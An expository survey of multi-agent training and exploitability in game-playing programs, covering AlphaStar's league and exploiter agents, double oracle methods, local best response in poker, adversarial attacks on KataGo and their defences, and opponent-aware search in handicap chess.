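Defend beats Attack, Attack beats Expand, and Expand beats Defend, a relationship that game theorists call non-transitive. No single plan is best, and only a player who picks among the three at random with equal probability wins half the games against every opponent.

In plain self-play, an agent trains against its own latest version. An agent that expands will learn to attack, then to defend, and then to expand again. Each version wins 80 per cent of its games against the previous one, so training appears to be going well, but it loses 80 per cent against the version before that. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) describes this as forgetting, since the agent can no longer beat opponents it once beat.

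Self-play can also lead an agent to abandon a good plan because it carries the plan out badly at first. An agent that has learned to fight with ground units will lose more games when it first tries aircraft, so training pushes it back to ground units. It would have to build the aircraft and use them well, over thousands of actions, before the plan led to more wins.

One remedy for cycling is fictitious self-play, in which the agent trains against an equal mixture of all its past versions. In a two-player zero-sum game, this mixture approaches an equilibrium. But DeepMind found that fictitious self-play was not enough to produce strong StarCraft agents. One reason is that most past versions are soon too weak for the agent to learn anything from, so it wastes games beating them.

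### Choosing the opponents that are hardest to beat

Vinyals and colleagues therefore introduced prioritised fictitious self-play, which gives more games to the past opponents that cause the agent trouble. Let x(B) be the agent's win rate against opponent B. The probability of choosing B is

f(x(B)) / Σ f(x(C))

where the sum covers all the candidate opponents C. The usual weighting is f(x) = (1 − x)^p. A larger p concentrates training more heavily on the hardest opponents, and an opponent that the agent always beats gets no games at all.

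Suppose an agent wins 90 per cent of its games against X, 50 per cent against Y and 20 per cent against Z. With p = 1, the weights are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.8. They add up to 1.4, so the agent plays Z in 0.8/1.4, or 57 per cent, of its games.

| Weighting | X (agent wins 90%) | Y (agent wins 50%) | Z (agent wins 20%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 1 − x | 7% | 36% | 57% |
| (1 − x)² | 1% | 28% | 71% |
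| x(1 − x) | 18% | 50% | 32% |

The last row is an alternative for agents that are struggling. It favours opponents of about the agent's own strength, because an agent that almost always loses learns little from its games.

Weighting matters most when only one opponent can exploit a serious weakness. Suppose an agent wins 95 per cent of its games against each of 99 past players but only 10 per cent against a specialist that has found a flaw. Under equal weighting, the agent plays the specialist in 1 per cent of its games, and raising its win rate there to 90 per cent would improve its average by only 0.8 percentage points. With weights of (1 − x)², it plays the specialist in about 77 per cent of its games until it learns to beat it. Vinyals and colleagues describe this as a smooth approximation to maximizing the agent's worst result instead of its average.

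### The league

Before any of these games, the researchers trained networks to imitate people, using 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22 per cent. They then improved each agent through reinforcement learning, which makes actions more likely if they tend to lead to wins. They penalised every agent for departing too far from human play. In some games, they also rewarded the main agents for following an opening from a human game, which kept unusual openings in use.

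The training population, called the league, had twelve learning agents in three roles. From time to time, each agent added a frozen copy of itself, called a player, to the pool of opponents.

| Role | Number | Opponents | When it adds a frozen copy | Whether it then restarts from the human-imitating network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | 3, one per race | 35% current main agents; 50% all past players; 15% past main agents it can no longer beat and past main exploiters | Every 2 billion steps | Never |
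| Main exploiter | 3, one per race | Current main agents, with some games against their past copies while it wins less than 20% | When it wins over 70% of games against all three main agents, or after 4 billion steps | Always |
| League exploiter | 6, two per race | All past players | When it wins over 70% of games against every player, or after 2 billion steps | 25% of the time |

The main agents and league exploiters chose past players by the prioritised rule. If a main agent had no forgotten opponents or strong exploiters to play, it used the spare 15 per cent for self-play. Main exploiters used the x(1 − x) weighting to choose past copies of the main agents, so they could work up to the current ones through opponents near their own level.

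A main exploiter trains to beat the current main agents. Once it succeeds or reaches its time limit, a frozen copy of it joins the pool, and the main agents have to learn to beat that copy. The exploiter then restarts from the network trained to imitate human players, which makes it more likely to find a different weakness next time. League exploiters train to find a strategy that beats every agent in the pool, because the main agents and all their past opponents might share a weakness. Neither kind of exploiter needs a sound strategy. The league has no agents that train specifically against the current league exploiters.

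Each agent learned from about 50,000 steps a second, so 2 billion steps took about 11 hours. The league ran for 44 days and produced almost 900 players. Vinyals and colleagues searched the league for cycles, in which A beat B, B beat C and C beat A, each in at least 70 per cent of games. They found about 3 million cycles that included an exploiter, but only about 200 among main agents alone. Newer main agents consistently beat older ones, so the main agents had not cycled through strategies during training, although the exploiters kept finding strategies that beat one another in cycles.

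### How much the exploiters added

To measure the effect of the exploiters, Vinyals and colleagues trained smaller leagues on one map, with Protoss on both sides. They measured average strength by Elo, a rating calculated from wins and losses against a fixed set of test agents. They measured worst-case strength by relative population performance, which is one league's expected result against another when each side chooses a mixture of its frozen players and the two mixtures are in equilibrium. A league will score badly if it has a weakness that none of its players can make up for.

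| Agents in the league | Elo of the main agents | Relative population performance |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
| Main agents and main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
| All three roles | 1,824 | 62% |

Adding both types of exploiter raised the main agents' Elo rating by 284 points. By the researchers' formula, an agent with that advantage wins about two games in three. Relative population performance rose much more, from 6 to 62 per cent, as one would expect if exploiters mainly remove weaknesses that ordinary opponents rarely attack. However, this measure covers the whole league, so some of the improvement may have come from exploiters in the mixture rather than from a more robust main agent. The Elo test set also contained league exploiters from the full training run, which may have favoured main agents trained against similar opponents.

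A separate experiment compared ways of choosing opponents in leagues that contained only main agents. It measured worst-case performance as an agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions, averaged over training.

| Opponents | Elo | Lowest win rate against a past version |
|---|---|---|
| Past versions, chosen equally | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past versions, prioritised | 1,273 | 70% |
| Latest version only (plain self-play) | 1,519 | 46% |
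| Half latest version, half prioritised | 1,540 | 71% |

Plain self-play produced a rating only 21 points below that of the combined method, but its agents forgot much more. If the researchers had measured only average strength, they would have had little reason to include past opponents. Prioritising raised the rating by 130 points without self-play but barely affected forgetting, which training against past versions had already reduced.

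These experiments lasted 10 billion steps, about 5 per cent of the full run. They show that exploiters help early in training but provide no direct evidence about the later weeks. In the full league, the main exploiters became less successful over time, which Vinyals and colleagues took as a sign that the main agents were growing more robust. But an exploiter might also fail because it is not good enough to find a remaining weakness.

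The main agents also improved against 17 agents outside the league, which had trained to follow hand-picked human strategies. These included a cannon rush, in which a player secretly builds gun towers beside the opponent's base early in the game. This test is more independent than matches within the league, but it covers only the strategies the researchers thought to include.

### Ranked matches against people

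The researchers tested AlphaStar on Battle.net, the game's official online service, against people who had agreed to take part. The matches were anonymous on both sides. AlphaStar played on four maps and had to move a camera around the map as people do. It could make at most 22 actions in five seconds and took about 110 milliseconds to respond to what it saw. A professional player, Dario Wünsch, approved these conditions, though he was also on the research team.

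| Race | Final rating | Games won in the final test |
|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 6,275 | 25 of 30 |
| Terran | 6,048 | 18 of 30 |
| Zerg | 5,835 | 18 of 30 |

Battle.net tries to find opponents of similar strength, so ratings are a better measure of AlphaStar's level than win rates. Its ratings placed it in the Grandmaster league with all three races and above 99.8 per cent of about 90,000 ranked players on the European server. The networks trained only to imitate people had an average rating of 3,699, better than 84 per cent of players.

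AlphaStar was far stronger than most people but not clearly superhuman. Wünsch's average rating over 200 recent games was 6,336, slightly higher than AlphaStar's best. In December 2018, an earlier version won all ten games of its two matches against Wünsch and another professional, Grzegorz Komincz. However, that version was not limited to a camera view, had looser limits on its actions, and played only one race on one map. Wünsch was also not playing his usual race.

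Vinyals and colleagues point out that the anonymous games did not directly measure how easily someone could exploit AlphaStar by playing it repeatedly. They had to stop an earlier test after 50 games because players had worked out which account was AlphaStar's, and they used several accounts in the final test partly to keep players from identifying it again.

### Exploitation in training and exploitation in play

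A main exploiter is a counter-strategy with no limit on its own exploitability, much like the pure best responses that Alberta researchers computed against poker programs in 2007. The Alberta researchers wanted to win more from the programs they had modelled, whereas DeepMind used its exploiters to improve the agent they targeted, which then played against people.

The finished AlphaStar does not adapt to a person's weaknesses, because its network stays fixed and its memory covers only the current game. It can respond to the units it sees. But if a person who always expands too early lost to the same early attack ten times, AlphaStar would be no more likely to use that attack in the eleventh game.

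Training with exploiter agents is closer to Libratus's self-improver than to the poker programs that modelled their opponents. Libratus used the professionals' bets to select which of its own weaknesses to repair overnight. AlphaStar's exploiter agents found weaknesses during training, so most of the repairs could take place before AlphaStar played against people.

A program that never adapts gives up possible wins against a predictable opponent, as does a rock-paper-scissors player who picks each move at random with equal probability. But StarCraft gives no extra reward for winning by a larger margin, so a program that already beats a weak player in 99 per cent of games can gain at most one percentage point by adapting to them. In poker, by contrast, a program that beats someone in every long match may still be winning only a small part of the money available.

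### Policy-space response oracles

The league is related to an earlier method, policy-space response oracles, from *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017). "Policy" is another word for strategy, and an "oracle" is a procedure that finds a best response. The method builds a population in four steps:

1. Start with one strategy for each player, such as random play.
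2. Have the strategies in the population play each other and record the results in a table.
3. Treat the table as a small game and calculate how each player should mix the strategies in it, for example by finding an equilibrium.
4. Train a new strategy to beat the opponent's mixture, add it to the population and return to step 2.

In the three-plan example, suppose the population starts with Expand. The best response is Attack, which is also the equilibrium when only those two plans are available. The process therefore adds Defend, the best response to Attack. With all three plans, the equilibrium is to mix them equally, and the process stops because no plan wins more than half its games against that mixture. Plain self-play would also go from Expand to Attack to Defend, but it would then return to Expand because it responds only to the latest plan.

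With two players, equilibrium mixtures and exact best responses, this process is the double oracle algorithm, which always reaches an equilibrium in a finite zero-sum game. Each round adds at least one new strategy until neither player has a better reply in the full game. The process must stop because the number of strategies is finite, and the final mixtures are an equilibrium because they are best responses to each other.

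That guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because it can take a very large number of rounds to reach and requires exact best responses. *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* (2024) constructs games in which the number of rounds grows exponentially with the size of the game. A trained agent may fall short of an exact best response, so its winnings give only a lower bound on exploitability, as with local best response in poker. *Games Over Observation Spaces in Multi-Agent Capture the Flag* (2026) uses approximate best responses for one side, so it claims only an approximate equilibrium among the strategies it has tested.

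AlphaStar's league has even less theoretical support. It doesn't calculate an equilibrium to choose training opponents, and the finished program is a single agent, whereas the theorem is about a mixture of the population. According to *An Empirical Study on Google Research Football Multi-agent Scenarios* (2023), a main agent in such a league is trained to beat every member of the population, rather than only a subset selected by game-theoretic analysis. No fixed plan can do this in a non-transitive game. A single network might come close by varying its openings and responding to what its scouts see, but nobody has proved that league training produces such a network.

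### Cost, remaining weaknesses and human data

Each of the twelve agents used 32 of Google's specialised processors for 44 days and had 16,000 games running at a time. Other teams had trouble reproducing the method on a smaller scale. *TStarBot-X* (2020) trained one main agent with two main exploiters and two league exploiters. When the exploiters trained for as many steps as AlphaStar's, a single training period took more than ten days, so few exploiters joined the league. With shorter periods, the exploiters could hardly catch up with the main agent, especially as it improved. The main agent became stronger throughout, but the paper reports that the league as a whole was significantly limited in strength and variety.

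The league also left weaknesses in AlphaStar. Huang, Wu and colleagues studied the published games in *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* (2023) and found that strong players had easily beaten AlphaStar with uncommon strategies such as the cannon rush. They say it rarely scouted effectively, so it often did not know what the opponent was doing. One of DeepMind's 17 test strategies was a cannon rush, but an agent trained to follow an opening may be less dangerous than a person who has mastered it.

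Finally, the league did not discover StarCraft strategy by itself. Vinyals and colleagues trained main agents with different amounts of human data:

| Use of human data | Elo |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only, no reinforcement learning | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning that starts from imitation | 1,020 |
| The same, with a penalty for departing from human play | 1,400 |
| The same, with rewards for following human openings | 1,540 |

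Without human data, the agents were worse than the game's easiest built-in opponent, which was rated 418. In these short experiments, human data added nearly five times as many points as the exploiters did. The exploiters also started from human play and were penalized for moving away from it, so they were probably more likely to find weaknesses near human strategies than weaknesses far from anything in human games.

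### Faster exploiters

Bairamian, Marcotte and colleagues (2023), in *Minimax Exploiter*, tried to reduce the cost by giving the exploiter more information. In an ordinary league, the exploiter learns only at the end of a game whether its moves worked. But the main agent it faces is a frozen network that estimates its own prospects in every position, and the researchers can read those estimates. A move that lowers them is probably a good one for the exploiter, which therefore receives the reward

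r − αγ · max Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the ordinary reward for winning or losing. Q(s′, a′) is the main agent's estimate of how well it will do from the next position s′ if it takes action a′, and the maximum is over its possible actions. The discount γ is slightly below 1 and reduces the weight of later results, and α sets how much the estimates count. The second term disappears when the game ends.

The estimates are least reliable in the positions that matter most to an exploiter. If the main agent has a blind spot, it may rate its position highly just before it loses, and the extra reward then discourages the exploiter from playing for that position. Bairamian and colleagues therefore keep α small, often 0.01, so that winning still counts far more than the extra reward. They tested this in Connect Four with an inaccurate opponent that looked only three moves ahead. An exploiter that relied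 entirely on the opponent's evaluations failed to learn, while one with α = 0.01 learned much faster than one that received only the final result.

The largest test used For Honor, a commercial game of sword duels. The league had one main agent and one main exploiter, and it used no human data and only two graphics processors. Bairamian and colleagues compared their exploiter with an ordinary one and with two others that received extra rewards for landing hits or avoiding them. In 100 hours, their exploiter succeeded 16 times in finding a way to win 85 per cent of duels against the main agent, while the ordinary exploiter succeeded 13 times. They then had the resulting main agents fight each other.

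| Main agent's training opponent | Win rate against the main agent from the new method |
|---|---|
| Ordinary exploiter | 20% |
| Exploiter rewarded for avoiding hits | 30% |
| Exploiter rewarded for landing hits | 34% |

The main agent from the new method beat all three others, although each agent was the best of only three training runs. Having more exploiters succeed did not always produce a better main agent. In the first 24 hours, the exploiter rewarded for avoiding hits succeeded more often than the ordinary one, but the main agent trained against it lost two-thirds of its duels against the main agent from the ordinary league. If exploiters keep finding similar weaknesses, the main agent may learn little from additional exploiters.

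### Directing the search for weaknesses

In a smaller copy of AlphaStar's league built by Huang and colleagues, the exploiters gradually stopped finding ways to beat the main agent. The researchers attribute this to how the exploiters search. An exploiter that restarts from human play and can try anything has little chance of finding a rare flaw in a strong opponent before its training time runs out.

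The program ROA-Star gives additional exploiters a particular opening to follow until the next restart. Some get the openings that the main agent wins with most often. These exploiters start from the main agent's current network, so they can concentrate on refining details. Others get openings that the main agent carries out poorly, which suggests it has not explored them. These exploiters start from human play and receive a reward for each correct building or unit until their first mistake, so they cannot collect rewards for easy items while leaving out an essential one.

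ROA-Star also has a network that estimates what the opponent has built out of sight, and agents receive a reward when scouting improves that estimate. This narrow form of opponent modelling helps the program respond to the opponent's plan in the current game, but it does not record a person's errors from one game to the next. Adding this feature raised the win rate of a five-day AlphaStar copy from 22 to 52 per cent against an opponent that relied on Stalkers, a type of Protoss unit. The gain against three other fixed strategies was between 6 and 10 percentage points.

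After ten days of training, Huang and colleagues tested the main agents from both leagues against every player in either league.

| Measure | AlphaStar copy | ROA-Star |
|---|---|---|
| Average win rate | 70.2% | 84.1% |
| Win rate against the most difficult opponent | 1% | 44% |
| Relative population performance | 22% | 78% |

The AlphaStar copy won 70 per cent of its games on average, but an opponent in one of the two leagues could beat it almost every time. This is strong evidence that better exploiters find weaknesses that the original exploiters miss. It does not establish that ROA-Star would beat the original AlphaStar, which trained more than four times as long and on more hardware.

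After 50 days of training, ROA-Star also played 20 games against each of three professionals, with both sides using Protoss on a single map. It won 32 of the 60 games, although its win rate fell as the players learned more about it. Huang and colleagues claim that ROA-Star needed orders of magnitude fewer resources than AlphaStar, but by their own figures, each of its agents ran about a seventh as many simultaneous games, processed between a fifth and a quarter as many steps per second, and used slightly more CPU cores.

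### League methods in 2026

Several recent projects train against a pool of earlier opponents without AlphaStar's continually learning exploiters. In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a racing agent faces its own past versions 75 per cent of the time and one of 20 fixed policies the rest of the time. Four of the 20 learned only to drive fast laps alone, so they ignore other racers. The other 16 came from agents that had trained together. Such agents had learned to coordinate with their training partners but not to work well with others, much as separately trained copies of DORA failed to cooperate in Diplomacy.

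The agent in *Constrained Command-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Strategy Selection in Real-Time Strategy Games* (2026) trains against hand-written programs, a strong existing agent and frozen copies of itself, with a new copy added every 200 updates. It uses AlphaStar's prioritised rule to choose among the frozen opponents. *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends the same rule because sampling opponents equally wastes training on those that are much too weak or too strong. This kind of pool takes little compute because the frozen opponents need no further training, but no agent in it is trained to find the learner's current weaknesses.

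Full leagues with exploiters need a lot of training even in simpler games. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares training methods in the fighting game Street Fighter. Its league has a main agent, a main exploiter and two league exploiters for each side. The league trained for about 700 million steps, while policy-space response oracles used about 250 million, so a stronger result for the league would not prove that exploiters make training more efficient.

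*AlphaExploitem* (2026) uses a league to teach a poker program to exploit weak players, which is almost the opposite of AlphaStar's purpose. The program trains against a pool of its strongest past versions. A new version replaces the lowest-rated member of the pool if it has a higher rating. The program also plays a wider range of older versions and a fixed set of hand-written players with deliberate, human-like flaws. Under AlphaStar's prioritised rule, the main agent would play almost no games against opponents this weak, because it would already beat them. They are useful in poker because a program that already beats them can still learn to win more.

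## Weaker programs that beat stronger ones

A program that beats every tournament opponent, or every professional, may still have a weakness that none of them found. To look for one, researchers build an opponent solely for that purpose and let it play the champion as often as necessary. Even if this opponent is a poor player in general, its winnings help establish how far the champion is from an equilibrium.

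### Local best response

*Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) introduced local best response, the standard test for no-limit hold'em programs. The tester needs to know how often the program would take each action with each possible pair of private cards. At the start of a hand, local best response assigns equal probability to every pair the program could hold. After each of the program's actions, local best response multiplies the probability of each pair by how often the program takes that action with it, then rescales the results to add up to one. Local best response has no access to the program's cards, but these probabilities are exact.

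Local best response then picks its own action on the assumption that nobody will bet again, so both players will check or call until the showdown. Let P be the pot, c the cost of calling and w the probability that its hand wins. Calling is worth

w·P − (1 − w)·c

For a bet of size b, let f be the probability that the opponent folds and w′ the probability of winning against the hands that don't fold. The bet is worth

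f·P + (1 − f)·[w′·(P + b) − (1 − w′)·(c + b)]

It takes the action with the highest value, or folds if no value is above zero.

Suppose the pot is $100, the opponent has checked, and local best response has a 30 per cent chance of winning. Checking is worth $30. If the opponent would fold to a $100 bet 70 per cent of the time, and local best response would win 10 per cent of the time when called, betting is worth 70 + 0.3 × (20 − 90), or $49. Local best response therefore bluffs, which works well against an opponent who folds too often.

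Local best response looks only one action ahead, so it can miss larger gains. The best reply to a player who always calls is to wait for all the public cards, then go all in with any hand that is more likely than not to win. With stacks of 200 big blinds, this earns about 50 big blinds per hand. Local best response earned only 34 when it could bet from the start, because it went all in too early. When Lisý and Bowling made it check or call in the first two betting rounds, it earned 49.

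### Results against poker programs

The table gives the winnings of local best response in mbb/game. In the last two columns, local best response could only check or call in the first two rounds. The DeepStack results come from Moravčík and colleagues.

| Program under test | Only folds and calls | Can also bet the pot or go all in | Can use 56 bet sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean (2013) | 1,048 | 4,040 | 5,062 |
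| Hyperborean (2014) | 721 | 3,852 | 4,675 |
| Slumbot (2016) | 522 | 4,020 | 3,763 |
| Act1 (2016) | 407 | 2,597 | 3,302 |
| Full Cards | −424 | −536 | 2,403 |
| DeepStack | −428 | −383 | −775 |

All four competition programs lost more than four times the 750 mbb/game that a player loses by folding every hand. In the 2016 competition, the margins between Slumbot, Act1 and the winner, Baby Tartanian8, had all been below 24 mbb/game. Lisý and Bowling did not test Baby Tartanian8, but they expected it to be highly exploitable too, because its designers had simplified its strategy to save disk space.

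Most of the programs' losses came from their card abstractions. Local best response won 4,789 mbb/game from the 2014 Hyperborean using only bet sizes the program was built to handle, so rounding unfamiliar bets was not the main problem. Local best response also beat all four competition programs without ever betting.

Full Cards, a test program with stacks of 100 big blinds, distinguishes every hand but was built with only two bet sizes. It lost heavily when local best response used other sizes. When limited to those two sizes, local best response lost 536 mbb/game, although an exact best response would have won 90. A strategy can therefore be exploitable even if local best response loses heavily to it.

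That caution also applies to DeepStack, but DeepStack beat local best response in the setting where Full Cards lost 2,403 mbb/game. It also won by 602 mbb/game when local best response could use many bet sizes right after the first three public cards, the point where DeepStack relies most on its neural network.

Another way to look for flaws in a program is to keep it fixed and train an opponent against it by reinforcement learning. *OpenHoldem* (2020) describes this approach for no-limit hold'em. *Approximate exploitability* (2020) applies it to several games and suggests that the amount of training the opponent needs is a measure of the fixed program's strength.

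### An attack on KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a board. A player captures a connected group of stones by filling every empty point next to it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Neither player has hidden information, so a perfect player would not need to randomise.

KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learned by self-play. It chooses moves with a neural network and a tree search, whose size Go programmers measure in visits per move. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) estimate in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits.

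They trained an attacker against it in this way:

1. They had a new, randomly initialised network play against a frozen copy of KataGo. The attacker learned only from its own moves, since its purpose was to beat KataGo and not to imitate it.
2. When the attacker searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could query this network about any position but could not see its internal weights.
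3. The attacker began with an early, weak version of KataGo. Whenever its win rate passed a threshold, it moved to a later version and eventually to versions with more search.

The first attacker won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13 per cent as much compute as KataGo. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the computer scoring rules. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing in such positions, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games in the next test.

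They trained a second attacker against this protected version. It lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically rates its chance of winning above 99 per cent for most of the game, and often notices the danger only one move before the capture. This attacker also beat the original KataGo without the passing rule:

| KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Games |
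|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

KataGo takes over an hour per move on good home hardware when it searches 10 million visits. The attacker used only 600 visits, and more search did not improve its play. Training the attacker took about 14 per cent of the compute used to train KataGo.

A perfect Go player who plays black and white equally often wins at least half of all games against anyone. By that standard, a program that loses 97 per cent of its games to one opponent is almost as exploitable as possible.

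The attacker beats KataGo but loses to human amateurs, who in turn lose to KataGo. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier argument that cycles like this become rare in games such as Go as players grow more skilled. That may still be true of cycles among strong players, since KataGo is the only strong player in this one.

Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and one of the researchers, studied the attacker's games and repeated the attack without help from a computer. On a public Go server, he won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot run by someone outside the team. He even won after letting the bot place nine extra stones before play, an advantage with which a human professional would almost certainly win.

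The attacking program did much worse against unfamiliar opponents. It won 6.1 per cent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs, because it still chose its moves by predicting KataGo's replies. People who understood its strategy beat both programs, as well as FineArt and Sai.

### Three defences

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08 per cent of its self-play games from positions with the ring attack already under way. The original attacker soon lost almost every game. Wang and colleagues then trained it further against the new KataGo, and it won 47 per cent of games at 4,096 visits using a slightly different ring.

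In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this defence and two others. They trained new attackers against each defended program.

| Defence | New attack | Defender's visits | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepared positions, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Prepared positions, December 2023 | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
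| Prepared positions, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, by the last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, by a separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| A different type of neural network | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

More search gave the December 2023 version of KataGo some protection. According to *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the study by the research institute FAR.AI, the ring attack's win rate fell from 65 to 27 per cent when KataGo used 65,536 visits. In the gift attack, which was new, KataGo lets the attacker capture two stones, expecting to take one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture. This brings one of the attacker's dead groups back to life. A forum comment on *Beyond the Board* points out that this mistake is only two or three moves deep,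 so search corrects it more easily than it corrects misjudged rings.

**Repeated attack and defence.** Tseng and colleagues alternately trained a defender against the latest attacker and an attacker against the latest defender. The defender played 18 per cent of its training games against the attacker and the rest against itself. With enough search, it usually learned to beat every attacker it had met. But the researchers also trained a separate attacker against only the final defender, skipping the eight before it. This attacker started as an early version of the original one, which could beat the undefended KataGo at one visit per move but did not yet use the ring attack. It used less than 5 per cent of the final defender's compute and won 81 per cent of games against it. Its win rate fell to 4 per cent when search increased to 4,096 visits per move.

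This method resembles AlphaStar's training against exploiter agents, but it uses one attacker at a time instead of a league. Finding new attacks took 18 times as much compute as learning to defend against them, so the defender trained against few of the possible variations of attack.

KataGo's convolutional network processes the board through small neighbourhoods, which might explain why it misjudges large rings. The researchers therefore trained a Go program with a vision transformer, a network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. They estimate that it plays at the level of top human players at 32,768 visits. A new attacker won 78 per cent of games against it even when it used 65,536 visits. The original attacker, which had never played it, won 2.5 per cent of games against it at 512 visits.

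Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause. A program whose only opponent shares its blind spots gains little from exploring positions that both misjudge. The same forum commenter adds that rings rarely occur in self-play, so the network gets too few examples to learn them well. People can apply one idea to every ring, so they find all the ring attacks about equally easy to answer. The trained defenders instead learned particular rings.

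### People against the Dota and StarCraft programs

OpenAI Five, OpenAI's program for the five-against-five video game Dota 2, beat the world champions in a best-of-three match in 2019. OpenAI then let the public play against it for four days to see whether anyone could exploit it consistently. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports that the program won 99.4 per cent of 7,257 games against 3,193 teams.

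That is about 44 losses. The average does not show whether they were accidents or whether a few teams had found a reliable method. A team that won ten games in a row with the same trick would have lowered the win rate by only 0.14 percentage points.

Brown and Sandholm write in their Pluribus paper that programs had beaten top players at Dota 2 and StarCraft II, but that people learned to beat the programs with more experience. They suggest this may be because the training methods did not guarantee convergence to an equilibrium, so the programs were not unbeatable in the way an equilibrium strategy is in a two-player zero-sum game. The argument applies to Dota 2 because teammates share one goal and can communicate freely, which makes each team in effect a single player.

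This explains why such weaknesses were possible, but a training method guaranteed to converge to an equilibrium might not have removed them. The competition poker programs used counterfactual regret minimisation, whose guarantee covers only the abstract game, and they lost heavily to local best response in the full game. Wang and colleagues note that idealised forms of self-play also converge to an equilibrium in theory, but KataGo's actual training left it open to the ring attack.

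### Do the failures support equilibrium play?

These failures are arguably a reason to get closer to equilibrium, since no opponent could have beaten an exact equilibrium strategy on average. Limit hold'em supports this view, because even a perfect opponent can win less than 1 mbb/game from Cepheus. DeepStack's results suggest that approximating equilibrium more closely also helps in no-limit hold'em. Adjusting to each opponent would not have fixed how KataGo evaluates rings, and might have given attackers something else to exploit.

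The failures also weaken the usual argument for equilibrium play in large games, which is that exploiting an opponent means giving up the guarantee of an equilibrium strategy. A program designed to play such a strategy lacks the guarantee if it falls short of equilibrium. In Go and no-limit hold'em, programs have beaten the best people or led tournaments while remaining extremely exploitable, so their designers could not use this argument to reject exploitation.

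One could still argue that the weaknesses of a fixed strategy are hard to find. All the programs that found them had long access to a target that did not change. Local best response knew the exact probability of each action its opponent might take. The ring attacker trained against a fixed copy of KataGo for the equivalent of 2,223 days on one graphics processor. Professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses before.

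Once someone has found a weakness, however, others may be able to exploit it without such access. Pelrine learned the ring attack from game records and used it against programs that the original attacker had never trained against. An unchanged program will keep losing to anyone who knows the method.

Tseng and colleagues therefore suggest defences that update a program while attackers are still looking for a weakness. They also propose training with populations of strategies, as in policy-space response oracles, or with the method behind DeepNash, a program that approximates an equilibrium in the board game Stratego. No one has yet tested these proposals by training a new attacker against the finished Go program, which is how the other three defences were defeated.

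## Handicap chess against human players

The attackers that beat KataGo steered it into positions it misjudged. A chess program has to steer human opponents in a similar way when it plays at odds, starting without one or more of its pieces. Chess has no hidden information, so every position is a win, a draw or a loss if neither side makes a mistake. Nobody has solved chess, but experts consider a player who starts without a knight or a queen to be lost, and engine analysis supports them. Every move the program can make then loses against a perfect opponent, so it can rank its moves only by making an assumption about the opponent's mistakes.

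### Choosing among losing moves

Suppose the program can play move A or move B, and the opponent has five possible replies to each. All five replies to A win for the opponent, while one reply to B wins and the other four draw. The table shows the program's average result, counting a draw as 0 and a loss as −1.

| Program's move | Perfect opponent | Opponent who replies at random | Opponent who finds a winning reply to B 90% of the time |
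|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| B | −1 | −0.2 | −0.9 |

Ordinary game-tree search, or minimax, assumes that the opponent always makes the reply that is worst for the program. It therefore rates A and B equally, although B is never worse than A and is better against an opponent who might make a mistake.

A chess engine can't search to the end of most games, so it ranks even losing moves using estimates based on material and other features. Those estimates indicate how well a move holds up against strong play, not how hard it is for a person to answer.

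Researchers first studied this problem in endgames small enough for a computer to solve. A king and queen can beat a king and rook, but the win is difficult. In 1977, grandmaster Walter Browne twice played the side with the queen against Belle, a program with perfect knowledge of the endgame. Browne could have captured the rook within 31 moves from either starting position, and he had 50 moves before the game became a draw. *Nosce Hostem* (Donkers, 2003) records that Browne drew the first game and won the second on the 50th move.

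Peter Jansen, whose doctoral thesis was *Using Knowledge About the Opponent in Game-Tree Search* (1992), developed two methods for the losing side. The first considers only moves that delay defeat as long as possible, and picks the one that leaves the opponent the smallest proportion of correct replies. In the example, that proportion is five out of five after A and one out of five after B. The second method estimates how likely a person is to choose each reply, and may pick a move that allows a slightly faster defeat if the opponent is more likely to make a mistake after it. According to Donkers, the second method did better against people than did programs that chose only among optimal moves.

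Whether such a sacrifice makes sense depends on the opponent. *Reference Fallible Endgame Play* represents a player's competence with a number, c, which is higher for better players. In one position with a queen against a rook, a move that brings defeat one move closer is the best choice only if the opponent's c is below 2.5.

### Search with an opponent model

Carmel and Markovitch (1994), in *The M\* Algorithm*, observed that minimax programs play the same way against a novice as against an expert. They replaced the perfect opponent in the search with a model of the actual one. The model includes an evaluation function for how good the opponent thinks each position is. A group in Maastricht developed a very similar method at the same time.

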